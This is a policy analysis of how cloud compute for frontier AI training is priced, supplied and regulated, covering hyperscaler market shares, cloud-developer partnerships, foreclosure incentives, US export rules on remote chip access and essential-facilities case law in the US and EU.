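# Governing access to cloud compute for frontier AI training

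## What training compute is and what can be regulated

Training compute is the computing work that goes into making an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Developers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single addition or multiplication. A model starts out as billions of arbitrary numbers, and training adjusts them repeatedly until the model's output fits the text, images or other data its developer has collected. The largest models, which the industry calls frontier models, take more than 10^26 FLOP. Few developers own enough machines to train one, so most rent them. Much of the supply belongs to three cloud companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google (the "hyperscalers"), which also make AI models or fund the companies that do.

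Governments can regulate the sale of cloud compute or restrict its use. Rules on sale can cover whether a cloud company may turn a customer away, what it may charge, and whether it may compete with the developers it supplies. Restrictions on use can bar certain buyers or certain kinds of training. The two approaches can conflict, because a company that must serve every customer cannot refuse one who worries a safety regulator.

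### What a frontier run buys

The main purchase is AI chips, processors that do many calculations at once. The dominant type is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which was first designed for images. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) explain in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* that training a model benefits from the same parallel arithmetic. Nvidia sells the best-known families, Hopper (which includes the H100) and Blackwell, while Google and Amazon design their own chips. A single company in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of these chips, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI.

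A frontier model is too big for one chip, so the developer spreads the model and its data over tens of thousands of chips in a cluster. These chips must constantly exchange partial results, and they sit idle if the links between them are slow. A developer therefore cannot do a frontier run on spare chips in fifty unconnected buildings without losing much of their speed. The cluster also needs power on an industrial scale. *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), a report by SemiAnalysis, a firm that follows the chip market, equates a 50-megawatt site with about 24,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or roughly two kilowatts per chip. The developer needs exclusive use of the whole cluster for months.

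The quantity that comes out is a product of four terms:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation × running time

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. Grunewald and Phenicie's *How AI Chips Are Made* cites an Epoch AI analysis that attributes about 40% of the growth in training compute to larger numbers of chips, 33% to longer runs and 27% to better chips. Runs cannot keep getting longer forever, and Epoch AI notes that if they stop, either growth slows after 2027 or developers must link even more chips.

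### Four ways to obtain it

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) points out that developers often rent compute because data centres cost so much to build. Rental arrangements vary widely, and the differences matter for regulation.

The simplest way to get cloud compute is to rent it by the hour, with no commitment. Providers set an hourly price and rarely change it, so when demand rises, capacity sells out before the price moves. This happened in early 2026, when SemiAnalysis found that on-demand capacity was gone for every type of chip. Half the providers it asked about only 64 Hopper chips had none left, and customers who held on-demand machines would not give them back.

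Most of the money is spent on contracts that reserve chips for a fixed term, from about three months to three years. Buyers and sellers negotiate these privately and seldom publish the price. The large specialist AI clouds, which mainly rent out AI chips and include CoreWeave, prefer terms of at least a year. Sellers typically want about a quarter of the price in advance.

AI companies that need the most compute commit for four or five years to a site of 50 or 100 megawatts, or more, that a partner equips to their design. The partner can then borrow against the contract. Sometimes a hyperscaler signs the lease with the specialist AI cloud, backs the deal with its credit rating and resells the capacity to the AI company. One firm may therefore own the chips, another sign the customer and a third train the model, so regulators writing a rule for "the provider" would have to specify which firm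 they mean.

The last way is to own the data centre. SpaceX, whose AI arm makes the Grok models, has the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Few companies can borrow as much as SpaceX. Elon Musk said in October 2026 that it had secured $40 billion in debt to buy more chips and expand its sites, as Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reported.

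### The independent developer and its bill

Nobody outside the leading companies knows exactly how much compute their models took to train. The largest published estimate for a training run is about 5×10^26 FLOP, for Grok 4, a 2025 model. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. Its estimates for individual models vary in quality. It inferred the compute for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet from the company's comments that training had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, so the top of its range was nearly ten times the bottom. It based its estimate for Claude Opus 4, 1.5×10^26 FLOP, on the probable size of an earlier, smaller model, and labels the estimate "Speculative".

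The leading closed models of 2026 lack even that. If fivefold growth has continued since Grok 4, the largest training runs now exceed 10^27 FLOP, but this is an extrapolation. Epoch AI's figure of around 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 is also an extrapolation. The first model above 10^26 FLOP in Epoch AI's data was Grok 3, in February 2025.

Now take a hypothetical company with no cloud of its own that wants to rent enough compute for one run the size of Grok 4's. This is the independent developer. Assume chips with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, 40% utilisation, and a price of $2.50 per chip-hour, meaning one chip for one hour. The rest is arithmetic:

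- Each chip does 10^15 × 0.4 = 4×10^14 useful FLOP per second.
- The run takes 5×10^26 ÷ 4×10^14 = 1.25×10^12 chip-seconds, or about 347 million chip-hours.
- On 100,000 chips it lasts about 3,470 hours, or 145 days.
- At $2.50 per chip-hour it costs about $870 million.

The assumed speed is that of an H100, and US export rules provide a way to check it. They rate chips by "total processing performance" (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each number it handles. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, equates 12 million TPP with about 750 H100s. That is about 16,000 TPP per chip, or 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. The utilisation figure is less certain. At 30%, the same run would take 193 days and cost $1.16 billion.

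The rental price is even less certain, and the total cost depends on it. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes an index that combines rental prices from many sellers and gives hyperscalers extra weight; its latest reading for the H100 is $2.82. In October 2026, Amazon's list price for prepaid blocks of H100s was more than twice as high, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), a survey that the vendor keeps up to date.

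| Price of one H100 | Per chip-hour | Cost of the run (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| One-year contract, October 2025 (SemiAnalysis) | $1.70 | $590 million |
| One-year contract, March 2026 (SemiAnalysis) | $2.35 | $820 million |
| Assumed price | $2.50 | $870 million |
| Composite index, latest reading (SemiAnalysis) | $2.82 | $980 million |
| Amazon's list price, prepaid blocks (IntuitionLabs) | $5.97 | $2.07 billion |

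The $2.50 figure is probably a little low for late 2026, but it is hard to say how low because the measures differ. The composite index is at its January level, whereas data from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, quoted by Asianet Newsable, show H100 rental prices up 35% over the year to October. SemiAnalysis brokers some rentals and sells its price data, so it sees deals that others do not but also has a stake in the market it describes.

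A bigger problem is that the $870 million covers only 145 days, and sellers prefer contracts that last years. Reserving 100,000 chips for twelve months at the same price would cost about $2.2 billion, and a seller that required a quarter of it in advance would need about $550 million upfront. A five-year commitment would cost about $11 billion. Buying 100,000 H100s at the $40,000 launch price that Narechania and Sitaraman give would cost $4 billion, not including buildings and power lines. The developer could sublet the capacity it does not need, as some renters already do, but it would then be running a small cloud business. For a buyer of this size, the contract length and the deposit may matter more than the hourly rate.

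All of this is in line with the scale of the industry. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, including the cost of running its models for customers.

### Rules on the sale and rules on the use

Input regulation governs access to an input, its price, its contract terms, and who may own the seller. Narechania and Sitaraman want to apply its traditional tools to AI, including open-access duties, bans on discrimination between customers, regulated rates, and structural separation, which bars the owner of an input from competing in the market that uses it. A use restriction limits who may have the input or what they may do with it. Heim and colleagues take this approach, proposing that cloud companies keep records of large customers, verify who those customers are and what they are doing, and in some cases cut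 off their compute.

Input regulation and use restrictions both usually apply to the cloud company, so a better way to distinguish them is by what a regulator must find out to establish a breach. If the regulator needs to examine only the seller's ownership, its offer and how it has treated its customers relative to one another, the rule is input regulation. A rule is a use restriction if the breach depends on whether a particular buyer or project may have compute at all.

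A price cap easily qualifies as input regulation, because a seller that charges more than the cap is in breach regardless of who the buyer is or what it trains. But in a shortage, a cap also affects who gets the chips. Buyers want more chips at the capped price than the seller can supply, so the seller must choose among them on some other basis, such as a bigger deposit, a longer contract, or a family connection. Something similar happened without a cap in the on-demand market of early 2026, when posted prices lagged behind demand and customers who already held machines kept them. A regulator that caps the price of compute will therefore soon need a rule for allocating it too.

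A ban on sales to named buyers is usually a use restriction, because it binds the seller in order to keep compute from the buyer. An exception would be a law that forbade a hyperscaler to reserve chips for its own AI subsidiary. That rule also names a buyer, but it belongs with input regulation because it addresses the seller's conflict of interest and the subsidiary could still rent from anyone else. If the buyer could lawfully go to another seller, the rule is probably about the sale.

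Reporting duties can serve either competition or safety regulation. Competition regulators need cloud companies to disclose their prices, their free capacity and the customers they have refused. Disclosing who is training large models helps safety regulators. The same records could serve both. The 2023 US executive order on AI, since revoked, focused on safety. It called for cloud companies to identify foreign customers and to report when those customers trained highly capable models. Such duties do not by themselves grant or restrict access to compute, and Heim and colleagues treat reporting as distinct from enforcement. They argue that cloud companies could probably recognise a large training run and measure its size from the billing data and basic technical data they already hold. The companies could not see what data the customer used, at least not without access to the customer's code.

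The fourth case, a licence required before compute changes hands, became real in November 2026, when the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, issued a rule on renting advanced chips remotely. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or certain other countries, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centres also need authorisation to use chips they already have for this purpose. This is a considerable change, because the agency had earlier advised that providing computing capacity fell outside its export rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*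 (2026).

By the test above, the November rule is a use restriction, even though the supplier or the data centre must hold the licence rather than the tenant. It applies according to who the computing is for and what it will be used for, regardless of price or contract terms. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule also covers customers who train or provide models for the restricted companies. The rule exempts computing for commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products or posts to show people. Its threshold is far below the frontier, since the independent developer's run would take about 53 years on 750 H100s. A licence can also be a form of input regulation, as it would be if a government licensed cloud companies on condition that they serve every customer on published terms.

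Some rules are both. In January 2026 the same agency revised its policy on exports of certain AI chips to China. The exporter must certify that the United States has enough of the product and that making it for China will not divert manufacturing capacity from similar or better chips for American users (Federal Register, 2026). This requirement governs access to a scarce input by putting American customers ahead of Chinese ones. The exporter must also certify that the recipient has adequate security procedures, a requirement that addresses what might happen to the chips after the sale.

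Screening rules can also affect competition. Screening costs money, which may deter smaller sellers, and it may give a hyperscaler a plausible justification for refusing to serve a rival. Heim and colleagues expect their proposals to have only a limited effect on competition, since they would reach only cloud companies with large AI infrastructure and customers with workloads worth tens to hundreds of millions of dollars or more. This is less reassuring for independent developers than for ordinary cloud customers, because independent developers are the customers the proposals are meant to cover.

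The case for governments to intervene on this developer's behalf depends first on whether a company with the money can already find several willing sellers. If it can't, the market may need access rules, and the best available evidence on whether they work is their record in telephone networks, electricity grids and data centres. Access rules also pose a safety risk, because they might oblige a cloud company to supply a developer whose model turns out to be dangerous.

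## Who controls the supply of training compute

The independent developer needs about 347 million chip-hours and has roughly $870 million to pay for them. Its bargaining position depends on how many companies could sell it those hours and whether any of them has market power. A seller has market power if it can profitably keep its price above the competitive level, or offer worse terms, for a long time.

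To judge who controls the supply of training compute, a regulator first defines the market, which is the list of products a customer would accept as substitutes. The usual test is whether a single company controlling every seller on the list could profitably raise the price by about 5%. If too many customers would switch to something off the list, the list is too short. For the independent developer, a 5% increase is about $43 million, and it could not avoid that by moving to ordinary servers or splitting the run among small clusters. Its market is therefore much narrower than "the cloud", although most published market shares cover the cloud as a whole.

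### Shares in three markets

The best figures for cloud services in general come from *Cloud Services Market Investigation* (2025), the result of an almost two-year investigation by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). The report separates infrastructure (rented processing, storage and networking) from platform services (tools for building and running software on that infrastructure). It gives market shares as ranges to protect confidential data.

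| Share of supply in the UK and European Economic Area, 2024 | Infrastructure | Platform services |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 30–40% | 20–30% |
| Amazon | 30–40% | 10–20% |
| Google | 5–10% | 5–10% |

A common measure of market concentration is the sum of the squares of companies' market shares. The three infrastructure shares alone give 1,825 at the bottom of their ranges and 3,300 at the top. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated above 1,800. The CMA also found that Microsoft and Amazon had earned returns well above their cost of capital for years, and that fewer than 1% of customers switch provider in a year. It concluded that both companies have significant market power in cloud services and recommended that its board consider special regulation for them. It later accepted voluntary commitments, as the law firm Steptoe's *UK Competition and Markets Authority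 accepts voluntary commitments to address cloud market* records.

The only figure for a wider area is a rougher one from Meyers and Bourreau (2025), who put the three hyperscalers' combined share of the public cloud at about 75% in *A Competition Policy for Cloud and AI*. Their paper comes from the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank whose members include companies and regulators. Amazon, Microsoft and the French and Belgian telecoms regulators supported the project, and Meyers and Bourreau state that the views are their own.

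The second possible market is accelerated compute, which is cloud capacity built on AI chips. The CMA describes the three hyperscalers as strong and other clouds as significantly weaker, but its summary gives no separate market share for this capacity. Meyers and Bourreau cite a market-research count in which the hyperscalers won almost all new AI projects on public clouds. That count is a poor guide to who supplies the chips, because it presumably treats a retailer's chatbot and a frontier training run as one project each.

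The CMA examined whether AI was changing competition for ordinary cloud services. It found that so far it was not, because few customers buy accelerated compute, most of them are AI developers, and it is no substitute for ordinary infrastructure. This finding does not show that the market for accelerated compute is itself competitive. It also means that Microsoft's 30–40% share cannot simply be applied to AI chips.

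The independent developer cares about a third market, for blocks of capacity big enough for a frontier run. There seem to be no published market shares for it. Shares would be hard to calculate even with full access to the sellers' books, because they depend on how much capacity each seller has free. The developer wants 100,000 linked chips for the same 145 days. A company with a fifth of the world's AI chips may have none to offer, because its own models and existing customers use them all. A much smaller company about to open a new site may be the only available seller in a given quarter.

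The CMA's *Cloud Infrastructure Services* (2025), the provisional report that preceded its decision, measured shares of general cloud supply by revenue, capacity and flows of new business. New business would be the most useful measure for frontier blocks, since revenue partly reflects contracts signed years ago. The geographic boundary would probably also be wider than for general cloud. Training doesn't serve users in real time, so a developer can train wherever there are chips and power, subject to export rules and its own security concerns. The sellers are plausibly the three hyperscalers, Oracle and a few specialist AI clouds such as CoreWeave. The number that could deliver in a given quarter changes with every large contract.

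### How the clouds are tied to developers

Several companies on that list have invested in developers that the newcomer would compete with. The most detailed account of these deals is *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff study by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). In January 2024 the agency ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent, Alphabet, to hand over their agreements and their internal documents on strategy and competition. The study uses what the companies supplied up to September 2024 and public information up to January 2025.

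The study is limited as evidence because it covered only three partnerships and did not attempt a full market analysis or assess whether anyone had broken the law. It also anonymised the internal documents, so readers often cannot tell which cloud company wrote what. The law firm Troutman's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) described the study's significance as uncertain after the change of administration.

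| Partnership (public reports compiled by the FTC, to January 2025) | Cloud company's investment | Developer's commitment to spend on that cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, excluding any commitment tied to Amazon's latest $4 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

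Cloud companies invest in AI developers, which spend a large part of the investment on the investor's own cloud. This lowers the investor's risk. According to the FTC, one cloud company noted internally that it could resell the capacity or use it itself if its partner ran out of money. The investors also share in the developers' success. Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares in Anthropic, and Microsoft had a right to part of OpenAI's profits, reportedly capped at $92 billion.

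The deals vary in how exclusive they are. Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in 2019 and built a supercomputer for OpenAI alone. By the spring of 2025 this exclusivity had loosened. Meyers and Bourreau cite OpenAI's $11.9 billion contract with CoreWeave and Stargate, its plan, announced with Oracle, to invest $500 billion in American AI infrastructure over four years. Anthropic has used both Amazon and Google throughout, although Amazon became its "primary training partner" in November 2024.

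The sums in the table are badly out of date. Anthropic agreed in 2023 to spend $4 billion with Amazon over five years. Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at more than twice that in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The older contracts still show how such deals work, but they are a poor guide to how much capacity the partners now commit.

Oracle has less of a conflict of interest because it does not sell its own foundation model. But OpenAI is a very large customer, which may be reason enough for Oracle to put OpenAI's orders first. Nvidia sells chips to all of these companies and would lose bargaining power if three of them bought nearly all of its supply. Meyers and Bourreau report that it has invested in CoreWeave and given some smaller clouds early access to new chips. Microsoft, Google, CoreWeave and Lambda reportedly got H100s before Amazon did. Nvidia's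 stake in CoreWeave therefore helps create an alternative to the hyperscalers, but that alternative depends on Nvidia for chips and some of its capital.

The most immediate effect of these ties on an outsider may be how long it waits for chips. According to one internal document in the FTC study, a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of scarce GPUs, which encouraged hoarding. In another, from 2023, a cloud company admits that it could not serve a growing number of startups that needed chips in bursts and could not sign long contracts. FTC staff did not know whether this had improved since. The documents show that large buyers who commit early get the chips, but neither shows a cloud company turning away a rival to protect its partner.

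A cloud company also learns about the business of the AI developer it partners with. The FTC found that some developers shared revenue figures, customer numbers and plans for future infrastructure with their cloud partners, and one cloud company described its partnership as a "crystal ball". An independent developer would reveal less, but if it asked for 100,000 chips for five months, the seller could still tell roughly how large a model it was training and when it expected to finish.

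Competition authorities have examined several partnerships between cloud providers and AI developers as possible mergers and taken no action against them. The European Commission concluded that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI did not qualify for merger review, and the FTC notes that the UK authority closed its inquiries into Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. Those cases depended largely on whether the investor had gained enough influence over the developer, and they did not settle how the investor would treat other developers.

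### When refusing a rival pays

Foreclosure means harming a rival by refusing it an input or selling it the input on worse terms. Authorities usually ask whether the seller can hurt the rival (ability), whether the seller would profit from doing so (incentive) and whether customers would end up worse off (effect).

Amazon and Google compete with Microsoft in cloud services but need its software, such as Windows Server, for many of their customers. The CMA found that Microsoft sometimes charged them more for this software than it charged its own cloud customers at retail, and that Amazon's and Google's estimated profit margins were consistent with partial foreclosure. The motive for refusing to supply compute is much harder to determine, because a chip-hour that goes to one developer is unavailable to every other, whereas Microsoft can sell another software licence without taking one from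 anybody else.

Suppose a cloud company makes its own AI models and the independent developer asks it for 347 million chip-hours. The price is $2.50 per chip-hour, and the cloud company's costs, including the chips, are $1.70, which leaves a margin of $0.80. The developer's finished model would earn a margin of $2 billion over its life. If that model never appears, 20% of its would-be customers choose the cloud company's model, and the rest go to other developers or do without. These numbers are invented, but a regulator would need to find out the real ones.

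- Refusing costs the cloud company 347 million × $0.80 = $278 million in lost sales.
- It gains 20% × $2 billion = $400 million in its AI business.
- Refusing therefore pays, by $122 million.

The more general condition is that refusal pays when:

chance that it stops the run × cloud company's stake in the competing AI business × share of customers who switch to that business × margin at stake > share of hours left unsold × margin per hour × number of hours

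The calculation above sets the chance, the stake and the share of unsold hours all at 100%. The result changes quickly with different assumptions.

| Situation | Lost on compute | Gained on AI | Net result of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case: no other seller, capacity not yet built | $278 million | $400 million | +$122 million |
| Scarcity: someone else buys all the hours at the same price | $0 | $400 million | +$400 million |
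| A rival cloud serves the developer | $278 million | $0 | −$278 million |
| Scarcity, and a rival cloud serves the developer | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Starting case, but the cloud company owns 25% of the AI business | $278 million | $100 million | −$178 million |
| Scarcity, and the cloud company owns 25% of the AI business | $0 | $100 million | +$100 million |

A cloud company that turns away a customer normally loses the sale, which is the main thing that protects customers from being refused. Customers lose this protection when compute is so scarce that every chip-hour has another buyer, because the company can then refuse them without losing revenue.

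A rival seller matters more than anything else in the table, because it takes away the gain from refusing. Even an uncertain rival can be enough, since in the starting case refusing pays only if the cloud company believes it has at least a 69% chance of stopping the run ($278 million ÷ $400 million). A shortage that lets one cloud company resell its hours probably means that the other clouds are full too, so the developer is most exposed when it has the fewest alternatives. The shortage of early 2026 looked much like this.

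Refusing would probably often be a mistake. If the chips are already in place and would otherwise sit idle, the cloud company saves little more than electricity by refusing, so it could lose nearly the whole $870 million. A successful model would also need compute to serve its users. If that took another 347 million chip-hours from the same cloud, refusing would cost $555 million and no longer be worthwhile. The resale case also assumes that the new buyer is harmless. If another independent developer with an equally good model buys the hours, the cloud company only replaces one competitor with another.

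A seller with market power may make more by charging a rival a higher price than by refusing to sell to it. At $3.30 per chip-hour, the cloud company's margin on the run would double to $555 million, more than it would make by refusing, and the developer's costs would rise by $278 million. The price the developer could get elsewhere limits how much the cloud company can charge. A regulator that looked only for refusals would miss this strategy. Without seeing what other customers pay, it is also hard to tell a discriminatory price from one that is high because of a shortage.

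The calculation doesn't measure the effect of the refusal. In this example, 80% of the lost customers go somewhere other than the cloud company's model. If they find something nearly as good, the refusal hurts the developer and few others. Losing one developer would matter more if only three or four companies can train at that scale.

### The case that the market is competitive

Meyers and Bourreau think the market shares make supply look less competitive than it is. They argue that market shares suit mature industries, where companies mainly compete on price for customers who already buy the product. In a young industry, they consider investment, innovation and whether new companies can raise money and grow more informative. They accept that the hyperscalers' position is a potential concern.

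The strongest evidence that the large cloud companies are not exploiting market power is their investment, which was set to reach about $250 billion in AI in 2025. Companies that exploit market power normally hold back supply to keep prices up, whereas these companies are expanding it. Microsoft and Google were also winning AI work despite trailing Amazon in the wider cloud market, so the three are at least competing with one another. The CMA cautions that investment on this scale can benefit customers and still deter smaller companies from entering or expanding.

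Another piece of evidence is a table, drawn mainly from UK data, of the clouds that 13 AI developers used. Eight of the 13 used more than one, which suggests that developers can make sellers compete for their business. But 11 used at least one hyperscaler, and the two that did not, EleutherAI and MosaicML, were not training the largest models. The chief executives of two others, Adept and Character AI, left for Amazon and Google respectively in 2024. Using two clouds is also weaker evidence of choice if the developer has promised to spend billions with one of them.

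Specialist AI clouds address the developer's problem more directly. CoreWeave, Lambda, Nebius and others build their data centres around AI chips, and Meyers and Bourreau suggest that some developers prefer them for that reason. They also have no reason to favour a model of their own. Their growth shows that a company can enter this market with borrowed money and access to Nvidia's chips. However, some of their capacity reaches developers through a hyperscaler, as when Microsoft has rented from CoreWeave. Anyone counting independent sellers should assign those chips to the company that decides who uses them.

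Meyers and Bourreau also expected the need for very large training runs to ease. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that it could make a strong model cheaply, and developers were putting more of their compute into fine-tuning and running finished models. Smaller clouds can do both. They acknowledge that having more sellers for running models might not give developers more choice for training them, which is the situation the independent developer faces. Grok 4, which has the highest estimated training compute published so far, came out a month after their paper, and there was little sign by then that frontier runs were shrinking.

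Some developers build their own data centers. In mid-2025 Meyers and Bourreau thought that only a few, such as Meta and Samsung, were large enough to do so. SpaceX now has Colossus 2, and OpenAI has Stargate. Because these companies can train without renting compute, they make it much harder for a hyperscaler to control AI by refusing to sell it. They are one reason to keep the share of customers who would switch to the cloud company's model as low as 20% in the calculation above. They don't help independent developers much unless they rent out their spare compute. Until they do, they compete with those developers' suppliers for the same chips.

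On balance, the evidence for the CERRE paper's view of AI as a whole is stronger than the evidence for any claim about the large blocks of compute used for frontier training. A company that wants to fine-tune a model can choose from many sellers, but one that wants 100,000 linked chips within a few months probably has a handful at best, and may have none during a shortage.

### Chips, memory and power

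If the shortage lies upstream of the cloud providers, high rental prices may have little to do with their market power. SemiAnalysis reports that the price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose 38% between October 2025 and March 2026. A cartel could cause such a rise, as could a surge in demand when supply is fixed. But a cartel would keep capacity off the market, whereas on-demand capacity had sold out, which looks more like scarcity.

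Chips are the most obvious constraint. Amazon told investors in October 2024 that it could use more AI capacity and that it mainly lacked chips, according to the FTC. An H100 costs $40,000, about four times as much as Nvidia's equivalent chip from two generations earlier, according to Meyers and Bourreau. If a cloud company pays that price and rents the chip out every hour for four years, the chip alone costs $1.14 per hour, nearly half of the assumed rental price. Buildings, networking and electricity add to that cost.

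Meyers and Bourreau cite a Barclays forecast that Nvidia will supply almost all of the chips for frontier training. That is probably too high, because Google trains on chips of its own design and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to train future models on Amazon's. But the FTC points out that developers can use those chips only through the cloud provider that designed them. Software written for one type of chip may not run on another, which also makes it hard to leave that provider. A developer that switches from Nvidia to these chips therefore becomes more dependent on a hyperscaler.

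Nvidia, Google and Amazon design different chips, but their supply is not independent because the same Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of them. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all of the high-bandwidth memory that sits next to the processor and feeds it data. A shortage of either chips or memory would affect Nvidia, Google and Amazon alike, and no cloud company could fix it by cutting its profit margin.

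Power and land are different, because a cloud company can secure them years before a competitor arrives. Meyers and Bourreau warn that slow planning and grid connections could preserve the existing market structure by favouring companies that already have data centres. A specialist AI cloud with money and chips would still lack a site with enough power to run them. In this case, a physical shortage gives the established cloud companies market power, even if they did nothing to cause it.

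Upstream suppliers probably limit how much training compute exists in 2026, while cloud companies decide who gets most of what is for sale. In the short run, access rules aimed at the cloud companies can change only who gets the compute. If every large cluster is already full, an order to serve the independent developer takes 100,000 chips away from another customer, and the regulator has to be able to justify making that customer wait.

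## When competition law can force a provider to supply a rival

If a hyperscaler that makes its own AI models refuses to sell compute to an independent developer, the developer could sue or complain to a competition authority. Its case would start out weak in both the United States and the European Union, because a company may normally choose its customers. American courts trace this freedom to a 1919 Supreme Court ruling. The main exception is for an essential facility, an input that a seller's rivals need and cannot duplicate. *The "Essential Facilities" Doctrine in EC Competition Law* (1999) gives the European Commission's 1992 definition: infrastructure "without access to which competitors cannot provide services to their customers".

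### The American cases

The exception began with railways. Terminal Railroad Association of St. Louis' *Appellees' Statement and Brief* (1911) states that fourteen railroads owned the company that ran the terminals at St. Louis. Government lawyers later wrote in a *Brief for the United States* that the city's geography kept any other railroad from getting in without using those terminals. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *United States v. Terminal Railroad Ass'n* (1912) that the joint ownership was illegal unless the terminal company served every railroad impartially. The remedy was simple because the owners already had terms among themselves and only had to extend them to outsiders. The case would be a poor precedent against three hyperscalers that each decide alone to refuse a customer.

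In *Otter Tail Power Co. v. United States* (1973), the U.S. Supreme Court found that an electric utility had illegally used its control over transmission to keep out competitors. Otter Tail sold electricity to households and businesses in 465 of the 510 towns in its area. When its franchise in a town expired, residents could vote to set up a municipal utility, which then needed wholesale power. Otter Tail refused to sell power to the new utilities in Elbow Lake and Hankinson, or to carry it to them from other suppliers, although it was able to. Elbow Lake built its own generating plant and eventually got a connection through the federal regulator. Hankinson gave up and renewed Otter Tail's franchise. The Court left the terms of future connections to the regulator. Three dissenting justices would have left the regulator to deal with the refusals as well.

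A federal appeals court later set out a test. MCI sold long-distance calls in competition with AT&T but needed AT&T's local networks to reach its customers' telephones. AT&T refused some of the connections. The Seventh Circuit's *MCI Communications Corp. v. AT&T Co* (1983) lists four things a plaintiff must prove:

1. A monopolist controls the essential facility.
2. A competitor cannot practically or reasonably duplicate it.
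3. The monopolist has denied the competitor the use of it.
4. It was feasible for the monopolist to provide it.

MCI succeeded on all four elements. Nobody could sensibly have laid a second set of wires to every home and office, and AT&T had no good business or technical reason for refusing.

The exception has been much narrower since the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004). A 1996 statute required Verizon to rent parts of its telephone network to rivals, and a customer of one rival sued, alleging that Verizon had filled rivals' orders late or not at all. The Court rejected the claim. It said it had never recognised the essential facilities doctrine, declined to decide whether the doctrine was valid, and added that the doctrine served no purpose where access already existed.

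In *Trinko*, the Court also limited the best remaining precedent, *Aspen Skiing* (1985), by placing it "at or near the outer boundary" of liability. In *Aspen Skiing*, a ski company ended a joint ticket that it had sold for years with a smaller rival, then refused to sell the rival its own lift tickets even at the retail price. The refusal suggested that the company was giving up profit to weaken a competitor. Some scholars think the Court trusted monopolists too much, and *Deconstructing Trinko* (2024) develops this criticism, but lower courts must follow *Trinko*.

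### The European cases

European law starts from a stricter test but has a newer exception. In the European Court of Justice's *Oscar Bronner GmbH & Co. KG v Mediaprint* (1998), an Austrian newspaper wanted a larger publisher, Mediaprint, to include it in its home-delivery service. The newspaper had less than 4% of national circulation and Mediaprint had 42%, according to Quimbee's *Oscar Bronner GmbH & Co. KG v. Mediaprint*. To win, the newspaper had to show that the refusal was likely to eliminate all competition from it, that Mediaprint had no objective justification, and that home delivery was indispensable, with "no actual or potential substitute". The court held that Mediaprint's service was not indispensable, because publishers could use the post or shops, or set up their own delivery rounds. The newspaper had to show that a second network would be uneconomic even for a publisher with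 a circulation like Mediaprint's, not just that a small newspaper could not afford one.

In February 2025 the same court relaxed this test in a case about Android Auto, Google's system for showing phone apps on a car's screen. The energy company Enel had an app, JuicePass, that helped drivers find and reserve charging stations. Google refused to make it work with Android Auto, first because it had no template for that kind of app and later citing security and limited resources. Italy's competition authority fined Google more than €102 million. Clifford Chance's *The Android Auto Judgment of the EU Court of Justice* (2025) points out that Google would have had a good defence under *Bronner*, since Enel remained successful without Android Auto.

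But under the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025), a rival need not prove that access is indispensable if the dominant company developed its platform intending to let others use it. Showing that access would make the rival's product more attractive and that the refusal hinders competition can be enough. The company may still refuse if providing access is technically impossible or would compromise the platform's security or integrity. Otherwise, it must do the work needed to provide access within a reasonable time and may be entitled to payment.

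### The developer's claim against the cloud company

The hardest part of the developer's case may be showing that the provider has monopoly power, as American law requires, or a dominant position, as EU law requires. American courts rarely find a monopoly when a firm's market share is below 50%, and EU authorities seldom find dominance below 40%. Microsoft and Amazon each have at most 40% of general cloud infrastructure in the UK and European Economic Area, and their shares of frontier-sized clusters are unknown. The developer could argue for a very narrow market, such as 100,000 linked chips available this quarter. One seller might have all of that market, but only until another opens a new site, and courts usually look for lasting power.

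If the developer can buy the hours from another cloud on similar terms, the first cloud's compute is not indispensable and the claim probably fails. It may fail even if the alternative is worse, as postal delivery was for the Austrian newspaper. Neither test includes a threshold for how much worse the alternative can be. At Amazon's list price, for instance, the developer would pay $2.07 billion instead of $870 million.

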